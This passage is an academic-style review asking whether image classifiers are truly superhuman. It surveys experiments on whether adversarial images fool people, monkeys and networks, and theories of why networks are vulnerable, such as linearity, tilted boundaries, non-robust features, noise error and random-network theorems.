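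Psychologists rely on this distinction when they compare different kinds of mind. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their favourite toys only because they have poor control of their hands. The same approach can also confirm a difference between minds. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, the researchers had better reason to think that the competence was missing.

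Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. Experimenters can give machines the limits that people have, give people the limits that machines have, or adapt the task to each. For instance, human vision is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, while a network may receive the whole picture at the same resolution. A network trained on ImageNet also has to choose one of its thousand labels, while a person can give any answer.

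This restriction on labels weakens some of the evidence for premise 3. A person can call a fooling image static, but an ordinary ImageNet network has no such label and must name an object. Piekniewski's street films have the same problem, since he himself complained that ImageNet has few labels for things of practical importance. He granted that a network trained on suitable categories would do better, but he thought the mistakes too absurd for the labels to be the whole explanation. The restriction doesn't explain errors on perturbed photographs so easily, because the correct label for the panda was on the list and the network had chosen it before the perturbation.

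The distinction applies to people as well. Nearly a quarter of A1's mistakes on ImageNet happened because A1 hadn't thought of the class, and those mistakes are weak evidence about A1's eyesight. A critic can therefore object that the networks' lead partly reflects the conditions of the test. But people who compare minds also make the opposite mistake of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias, which Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013, and complains that critics are sceptical of machine performance but seldom of human performance. Premise 2 is open to this charge if its defenders merely assume that people have no comparable failures.

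Competence hardly matters to someone choosing between a network and a person for a job. If a baggage scanner misses a knife, it doesn't help that it could have recognised the knife under other conditions. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance bears on claims about general visual ability, where it can become too easy to excuse a failure as mere performance. The remedy is to remove the supposed obstacle, as Nim's teachers did. In Go, the obvious candidate is a lack of search. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 10 million visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72%. Lack of search therefore accounted for some of the losses, but KataGo still lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat, even with far more search than it needs to beat any professional.

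## Whether people can be fooled in the same way

Critics of the superhuman claim assume that people have no failure comparable to a network's failure on adversarial images. They usually point out that nobody sees a gibbon in the altered panda, but Goodfellow and colleagues made that picture using GoogLeNet's gradient, and nobody has been able to obtain the equivalent for a brain. A fairer test would use pictures made to fool people, which several groups have tried to make since 2018.

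### Attacking a system without its gradient

In an online discussion of fooling images in January 2015, one commenter wondered whether someone who completely understood the commenter's visual processing could convince them that an essentially random picture was a lion. Another replied that nobody could do anything remotely like that to a human visual cortex, and that it was hard to see how to test the idea without first solving AI. A third thought that a detailed enough understanding of the visual cortex, or a simulated mouse, might be enough to test it.

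Measuring a person's gradient by trial and error would take impractically long. Suppose an experimenter changes one of a photograph's 150,528 numbers to see whether the person becomes more likely to answer "cat". Detecting a shift of one percentage point in a two-way choice takes about 10,000 trials, which give a standard error of half a point. At two seconds a trial, with no breaks, testing every number this way would take about 95 years. The effect of a single number is probably far smaller than one point, so detecting it would take even more trials.

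Researchers have therefore used networks as substitutes for the brain and tested whether adversarial images made to fool the networks also fool people. If they don't, people may be resistant, or the networks may be poor copies of human vision. These experiments can show that people are at least somewhat vulnerable, but not how vulnerable they would be to an attacker with full access to the brain.

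The experiments can also succeed in two different ways. A perturbation may raise the share of people who answer "cat" by a few percentage points, perhaps by swaying those who would otherwise have guessed. Or it may make a person confidently name the wrong object, even with plenty of time and the option to say "I don't know". The critics' premise is about the second kind of error, because that is how networks fail.

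### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, the 2018 paper by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, describes the first thorough attempt to fool people this way. The team attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because images that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details people would miss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is easy to notice.

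Each of 38 people looked at a cross on a screen, saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten high-contrast masking patterns for 20 milliseconds each. They pressed one of two buttons to say whether the picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so small changes in accuracy were easier to detect.

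A visible perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture worse. As a control, the team added the same perturbations upside down, which kept their size and statistics but stopped them lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that the team had not used to design the attack, while the upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

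Most people did worse with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 on pets, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their experiment had the same design and the same numbers of participants, so their figure probably isn't independent evidence.

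In another condition, neither button was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

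People with no time limit generally saw the right animal. Elsayed and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The first is that the brain has many feedback connections that these networks lack, and a longer look may give it time to use them to correct a first impression. The second is that people with no time limit may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which attacks on networks without feedback don't find.

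A later test suggests that damage to the picture causes part of the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledged that changes of 32 levels might hide parts of the animal that people need to see.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

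Veerabadran and colleagues then tried perturbations of 2 to 16 levels, which are typical of attacks on networks, and let people look for as long as they liked. With changes this small, the original object nearly always determines people's answers. So the team showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. If the photograph was of an omelette, only the perturbations could help people choose.

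They ran three main experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people:

- Both pictures showed an object of the named class. One perturbation made networks more confident of that class and the other made them less confident.
- One perturbation pushed the picture towards a wrong class, and the other was its mirror image.
- The two perturbations pushed the picture towards different wrong classes, such as cat and truck. People answered "which is more like a cat?" in some blocks of trials and "which is more like a truck?" in others.

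In the third design, people gave different answers about the same pair depending on the question, so they were not merely picking the more distorted picture. In all three experiments, people chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance. The difference was about 3 to 7 percentage points when averaged over the four perturbation sizes, and it was larger for larger perturbations.

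Even a perturbation of 2 levels had a reliable effect. In the third experiment, people agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials at that size, while a network not used to make the images agreed on 85.3%. If a viewer follows the perturbation on a share s of the trials and guesses on the rest, the rate of agreement is s + (1 − s)/2, which makes s 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

People also made relatively few errors when they had to name single pictures, even at 16 levels. The experiments therefore show that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that they make the same mistakes, since someone can judge that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another without mistaking either for a cat. The team thinks people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images.

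### Turning one animal into another

Much larger effects come from networks made resistant to adversarial images by training on them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to make images to show people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Their 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking image afterwards, and then chose from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

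The largest L2 budget in the main comparison was 30. Two pictures of that size can be at most about 388 apart, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly across an image shifts each pixel's color values by about 20 brightness levels, roughly twelve times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed to make AlexNet assign a label of their choice. Random changes of this size have little effect on what people see.

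Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people either. With perturbations made using a resistant ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Those designed to suggest a particular animal led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This method also worked when it started from photographs found on the internet (55%) or from random noise (70%), although the images made from noise often didn't look convincing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category, so these errors don't depend on a very short glimpse.

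Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network of the same design and training, which they had not used to make the images. It took a perturbation about twice as large to affect people as much as that network. The researchers stressed that nobody can make a white-box attack on human vision, so images that fool people more effectively may exist, and the gap between people and resistant networks may be smaller than it looks.

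It is less clear that people were fooled. The perturbation may have changed what the picture shows, as in the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues ruled invalid, and the new answer would then be right. The images made for time-limited viewers avoid this problem because people who looked for longer still saw the original animal. Here, the longer viewing times gave no such independent check. Also, none of the nine buttons let people answer that a picture showed a mixture of two animals, or nothing in particular.

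On either reading, people's answers are less stable than most researchers had assumed, and a critic who counts a network's changed answers on such pictures as mistakes must also count people's. But ordinary networks fail on far smaller changes, which people barely respond to.

### Neurons in a monkey

An experiment on a monkey is the closest anyone has come to attacking a brain directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. They fitted a network to predict the responses at those sites, used PGD on the network to find images that should change the responses, and showed the monkey each image for 100 milliseconds. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the cycle over six days.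 At the smallest perturbation budget, the changes in response grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, which suggests that the neurons were much more sensitive than the first attacks had shown.

The team limited the perturbations to L2 distances of between 1 and 10. A distance of 1 is less than the change made by turning one pixel from black to white, yet all the recorded sites were sensitive to perturbations in this range. For each site, the team also perturbed photographs from the category it responded to least. At a distance of 10, they could raise its response to these photographs to about 310 spikes per second, compared with an average of 216 for the category it normally responded to most.

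Guo and colleagues compared the sites with units in the layer just before the final classification in several networks. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sensitivity measured in the monkey is also a lower bound, because the attack on its neurons used an imperfect model of them, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients.

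This may reveal little about what the monkey saw. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, pointed out that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons aren't. If many neurons together represent "dog", an attack on one may change its response without much effect on the overall pattern. They assumed that the monkey wasn't fooled, which the experiment did not test. A 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe, did test behaviour. It used images generated with a network trained to match face-selective neurons. These images shifted the choices of both monkeys and people in the predicted direction, but the changes to the images were not subtle.

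More recent work has looked at human brains and individual viewers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applied perturbations to network models fitted to existing scans of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The researchers kept most perturbations below the size that people could detect in a pilot test, but acknowledged that the effect of such patterns on real brain responses was unknown. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a way to steer particular people's choices with pictures near the boundary between two of a network's categories. The most successful category pairs included bird and monkey, and frog and turtle. These pictures are ambiguous by design, so a person who gives the intended answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

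### Guessing the network's label

Other experiments have tested whether people can see why a network gives an adversarial image its label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which Firestone wrote with Zhenglong Zhou in 2019, reports eight such experiments. In most, the researchers told people that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess its answer. The researchers concluded that people's judgements were robustly related to the machine's.

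Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and thought the agreement was much weaker than it sounded. In the table, the "people above chance" column shows the measure Zhou and Firestone emphasised, and the average agreement comes mostly from the reanalysis.

| Pictures | Choices offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
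|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same images | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same images, asked "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | Eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
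| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many choices. Someone who picks at random from 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average, so two matches count as above chance, even with 46 mismatches. The original method also counted half of the people with exactly one match as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing. Of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, none matched the network on even half of the pictures.

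Agreement with the network varied widely between pictures. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and many people chose that label. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Other images had a colour or shape that ruled out some labels but fitted several. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used ten such pictures to test how much this mattered. One was a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence, choosing from a thousand labels. People chose the network's labels 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. When the alternatives also fitted the visible features (lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve), the rate was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

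Their four other experiments also found that agreement depended on the choice of pictures:

- For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance with the fooling images that people had rated most like the category, and below chance with those they had rated least like it.
- Agreement was 26% on fooling images made for ImageNet networks, and close to the 10% expected by chance on those made for MNIST networks.
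- With newly made static, people agreed with the network no more often than chance on any image.
- On pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement was above chance when the other labels were random and below chance when they shared the picture's visible features.

The pictures that fooled many networks are also relevant to Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture. They propose that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the image is robust and transfers between systems, and the attacked system recognises ordinary images as well as people do. The results with random labels fit this only weakly. People did see some resemblance, but it was seldom specific enough for them to pick out the network's label from plausible alternatives.

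The two groups also disagree about why people can't decipher some images. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone would see the gibbon in the panda, and blamed the limits of the human eye. If the eye can't resolve a pattern, the failure isn't evidence about how the brain recognises objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or pose, and people can easily see those changes. They added that the same algorithm had produced some images that people could decipher and some that they couldn't, and they saw no reason to think that only the second kind relied on details too fine to see.

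The two groups' main findings can both be true. People do better than chance at guessing the labels of many adversarial images, but are still usually wrong when they have many labels to choose from. The reanalysis gives the better idea of how much people and networks have in common. Neither result shows that people are fooled, because people can guess a machine's answer without believing it. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to actually be one, but an ImageNet network has no way to express the difference.

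### Pictures that only the network can name

An attacker can also turn the test round and make pictures on which people fail and the network doesn't. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies large changes that leave the network's correct answer as it was. With D for the distance between two pictures and ε_l for a lower limit on that distance, the altered picture x′ must satisfy

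D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y.

The procedure lowers the loss for the correct label, whereas an ordinary attack raises it. Whenever a step leaves the picture too close to the original, a projection moves it out to the required distance. The picture looks increasingly like coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still assigns it the original label with a confidence close to 1.

Borji ran a small pilot in which five people made 260 judgements in total and could answer "cannot tell". CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 numbers, so the largest L2 distance here, 16, changes each number by about 74 brightness levels on average.

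| L2 distance | Network correct | People correct | People correct with random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

Each figure for the altered pictures rests on 12 to 23 judgements. At the two largest distances, the gap between people and the network is too big to be chance, even with so few judgements. The difference between the altered pictures and random noise could be chance, so the pilot can't show whether people fail because of the way the attack arranges the changes or just because so much of the picture is gone.

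Borji also used other programs as stand-ins for people. At a distance of 16, a second CIFAR-10 network got 48.5% of the altered pictures right, but only 14.5% of pictures with random noise of the same size, so the attack had left more recognisable content than the noise had. At ImageNet scale, CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, got only 33% of the altered pictures right, compared with 61% of the noisy ones. However, these programs may fail for reasons that don't apply to people.

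The study kept only pictures that the network still labelled correctly, which guaranteed it a score of 100%. People scored 8%, so by benchmark accuracy the network is superhuman on these pictures. An attacker who has the network's gradient can make pictures on which the network looks either better or worse than people. Any comparison that uses pictures optimised for the network has this problem, whichever side scores higher.

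People also failed differently from networks. At the largest distance, they chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials, which seems a sensible answer to coloured noise. A network that labels the same noise "horse" is scored as correct only because the noise began as a photograph of a horse.

### The comparison with optical illusions

People make systematic visual errors, as optical illusions show. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Most viewers see the same line as longer, and still do after measuring both. Adversarial images also exploit regular features of a system, and often work on several networks. Elsayed and colleagues described their images as a new class of illusion, shared by people and machines, because of the bias they measured in time-limited viewers.

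Most illusions affect judgements of length, brightness, colour or depth. Someone who misjudges the length of a line still knows that it is a line, while a network that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong about what is in the picture. Szegedy and colleagues could make an adversarial version of every picture they tried, but nobody has a procedure for adding an imperceptible pattern to any photograph that makes an unhurried viewer confidently misname its subject. Some of this difference may arise because attackers can follow a network's gradient, whereas people discovered the classic illusions without one.

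Ambiguous figures, such as the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, are a poor match for a different reason. If a picture fits both labels equally well, neither answer is an error. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) describes tests in which 20 people labelled pictures as duck or rabbit and another 20 labelled pictures as elephant or rabbit. Such tests can still reveal whether people and networks switch from one label to the other at the same point.

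A person can also learn that an appearance is misleading and stop relying on it. After measuring the two lines, viewers say the lines are equal, although they still look unequal. An ordinary classifier goes from pixels to label in a single pass, so it has no later step in which to correct the label.

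## Why networks are fooled and what this says about what they recognise

When GoogLeNet labels the altered panda a gibbon, critics of the superhuman claim infer that the network was relying on something other than the animal, such as a texture or a faint pattern in the pixels. Whether that follows depends on why the attack works. If the perturbation imitates a pattern that the network normally uses to identify gibbons, the mistake shows what the network relies on when it is right. But the mistake is poor evidence of how the network recognises ordinary photographs if the perturbation exploits a flaw that doesn't affect how they are labelled.

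### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues offered only an analogy with the rational numbers. A randomly chosen real number is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. If adversarial images were like this, the errors would lie in small pockets that a test set would miss, though an attacker could find one near every photograph. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence that the errors don't lie in small pockets. When they changed an image of a digit further and further in the direction of an attack, the wrong label persisted over a wide range.

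Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are fooled because they are too linear, which lets tiny changes add up. Designers make deep networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. The ReLU, a common component, for example, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

To test this, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared ordinary networks with an RBF network, a less linear kind whose units respond only to pictures close to a stored pattern. With ε = 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It can't replace an ordinary network because it performs badly on pictures unlike its stored patterns.

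The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights will line up with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and showed them to two other classifiers, an RBF network and a classifier with no hidden layers. When the classifier with no hidden layers and the maxout network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong choice in 54.3% of such cases. Random choice among the wrong digits would give 11%.

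Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope can change at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line crosses. They drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method. These lines crossed many borders, so the networks were not linear along them. The lines also usually crossed more borders than lines of the same length in random directions (a median of 1.36 times as many in one comparison).

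Crossing borders would hardly matter if the gradient stayed about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the rest of the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer borders than ordinary ones, so the more resistant networks were also more linear.

These measurements rule out a strict version of the linear explanation. A looser version is that the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to the slope further along but still points towards some mistake. Carlini and Wagner's results fit this version. In their tests, a single gradient step always made Inception v3 give a wrong label, but almost never a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

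The looser version supports the critics a little, because the attack exploits the same weights that label ordinary photographs. But this version only describes how a network combines evidence, and that evidence could still come from the object.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin agreed that some linear classifiers have adversarial images but denied that linearity and many pixels are enough to cause them. More pixels let an attacker shift the score further, but they also make the score larger. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

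They also invented a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. In both classes the left half of the picture is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black towards white, and people would change their answer too.

One explanation is geometrical. Photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pictures. Two classes can be pictured as the left and right halves of a sheet of paper on a table, with the network's boundary between them as an upright wall along the middle. A point has to travel across the paper to reach the wall. If the wall is tilted until it almost lies on one half of the paper, it still meets the paper along the same line and separates the two halves perfectly, but a point under it can reach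 it by moving a short way upwards. "Upwards" stands for a direction in which real photographs hardly vary, so a test set would not reveal the tilt.

Tanay and Griffin calculated how little a tilt can affect accuracy. Suppose the pictures follow a normal distribution with variance v across the sheet and a much smaller variance u in the thin direction. If the boundary tilts from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂, the share of pictures that change label is

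(1/π) · [arctan(√(u/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(u/v) · tan θ₁)].

If u is a millionth of v, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the pictures. But for a picture one unit from the dividing line, measured across the sheet, the tilt cuts the distance to the boundary from 0.99 units to 0.16.

Some tilts improve accuracy because the thin direction carries real information about the class, while others only fit chance patterns in the training set. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training data, prevented the most extreme tilts. Deep networks are harder to account for, because the mathematics covers only linear classifiers and Tanay and Griffin called their drawing of the general case a severe oversimplification. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found that standard forms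 of regularisation did little to protect deep networks.

A tilt that improves accuracy supports the critics' premise, because it means the network relies on a faint pattern. A useless tilt weakens the premise, since the network may label ordinary photographs by the object and still be easy to fool if the attack uses a direction in which those photographs hardly vary.

### Patterns that predict labels but that people cannot see

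Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks learn faint patterns because those patterns help them label new photographs correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

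which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if

E[ min y · f(x + r) ] > 0, where the minimum is over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict an image's label but stops doing so reliably when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the image. This definition doesn't mention people. People fail to see these features because researchers limit the changes to ones too small for people to notice.

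Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the use of such features. Suppose a visible feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while a faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed and independent, a classifier using only the visible feature is right for 84% of pictures, and one using only the faint feature is right for 98%. The best classifier gives the faint feature 40 times as much weight as the visible one and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the features by a total distance of 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 9%. The same attack would cut the accuracy of the classifier using only the visible feature from 84% to 79%. The faint feature is also a direction of low variance, so relying on it is an example of a tilt that improves accuracy.

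To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the faint patterns matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list.
3. They used 100 steps of PGD to alter the picture so that the network would give it the target label. The L2 budget was 0.5, which is about two brightness levels if spread evenly over the picture.
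4. They discarded the original label and stored the altered picture under the target label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with the correct labels.

People would think the new training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "frog". The researchers repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

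| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, more than half of the original classes are dog breeds.

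The fixed rule is the stricter test. If every training picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, a network that learned from visible shapes would label the dogs in the test set as frogs and score close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They built a training set that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they started with an unrelated picture and altered it until the resistant network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. An ordinary network trained on the results scored 85.4% on clean test pictures and 21.9% under attack with a budget of 0.5. The same kind of network trained on the original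 pictures scored 95.3% and 0%. The training method was the same both times, so the weakness depends at least partly on the pictures. The resistant network scored 70.9% under the same attack, so training on the new set reproduced only part of its resistance.

This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should find similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Adversarial images made for the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

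On this view, training is "too smart" rather than "too dumb", as the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts it, because the network learns patterns that do predict the label. Another network mistook a leopard-print sofa for a big cat for much the same reason, since spots do predict leopards. The difference is that people can see spots but can't see the patterns that fool a network in an adversarial image.

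This is the best evidence that networks track faint patterns, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on them. The new network had to use these patterns to learn from the relabelled pictures, whereas an ordinary network can also learn from visible shapes.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in August 2019. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial images that exploit faults in the classifier and have nothing to do with the distribution of photographs. His perturbations did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on the images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist and claim only that useful faint patterns are one source of the weakness.

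A second reply was that the attack might have added some visible cues for the target class along with the faint ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that when the target labels were random, robust features accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This weakens the result for random targets. Visible cues are a less likely explanation when the targets follow a rule, because any cues for the new label would have to compete with the much stronger shape of the original object.

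*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether the faint patterns are separate from the visible ones. It distinguishes quirks of the dataset from small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with robust, recognisable features. A perturbation of the second kind might contain fragments of a gibbon's appearance that are too small or scattered for people to recognise. A network that responds to these fragments is responding to part of how the object looks, which is less damaging to the case that it recognises objects than a response to a quirk of the dataset would be.

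### Errors in random noise

Nic Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a network's resistance to adversarial images is directly related to how well it copes with random noise, a more ordinary problem.

A flat boundary shows how the two are connected. Suppose a photograph lies at an L2 distance d from the boundary, and someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The share of noisy versions that the network gets wrong is therefore

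p = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the network gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong, d is 2.33σ. But the noise covers 150,528 numbers, so its total length is typically √150,528 × σ, or 388σ. The nearest mistake is thus about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy version is. Even if the error rate in noise were one in a million, the nearest mistake would still be about 82 times closer.

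Noise with a standard deviation of 26 brightness levels is plainly visible. If a network had a 1% error rate under this noise, the nearest image it misclassified would differ from the original by an average of less than a fifth of a level per number.

Real boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result for any shape. If 1% of the noisy versions are wrong, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of a mistake. The theorem measures distance from the noisy pictures, so it doesn't establish how close a mistake lies to the clean photograph. It would also apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. People make mistakes in heavy enough noise, so they too would have mistakes at distances much smaller than the size of the noise. The more noise a viewer can tolerate, the further away those mistakes can be.

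Ilyas and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't account for why networks make mistakes in noise. They suggest that noise disrupts non-robust features more than robust ones, which would make the two explanations compatible. Other researchers argue that, for some kinds of data, any boundary must pass close to a large share of the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues similarly reply that such limits may exist, but geometry can't be the whole explanation because people have trained reasonably resistant networks on standard datasets.

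If Ford and colleagues are right, an adversarial image causes an ordinary error that an attacker has searched for, and we can learn no more about recognition from it than from a mistake on a grainy photograph. That weakens the premise. Defenders of the intended-task reply would also find it harder to treat adversarial images as a separate problem, since real cameras produce noise.

### A theorem about untrained networks

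In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that many convolutional networks can be fooled before they have learned anything. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The weights are independent random draws from normal distributions, as they commonly are at the start of training.
- The network chooses between two labels and has a fixed number of layers. The number of values it stores at each position in the picture doesn't grow much from one layer to the next.
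- The network's nonlinear function is smooth. This excludes the standard ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.
- No input value is larger than 1 in size, and the picture has enough positions.

For any fixed picture that meets these conditions, there is a probability of at least 95% that a single step along the gradient changes the label. The length of the step stays below a constant however large the picture is. If most of the picture's N numbers are not close to zero, the perturbation r satisfies

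‖r‖ ≤ K · ‖x‖/√N,

where K depends on the design of the network. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, that is K/388 of the picture's own length. The theorem doesn't give a value for K, so it can't predict the budget needed for a particular network. Apart from the constant, no general result could do better, because even a random linear classifier requires changes of this order.

The proof uses three facts about the network's score, whose sign determines the label. Each holds with high probability, for some constants a and C:

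1. The score is at most a in size.
2. The length of the gradient is at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

It follows that the gradient's length stays at or above 2C/3 throughout that distance. If the score is positive, an attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

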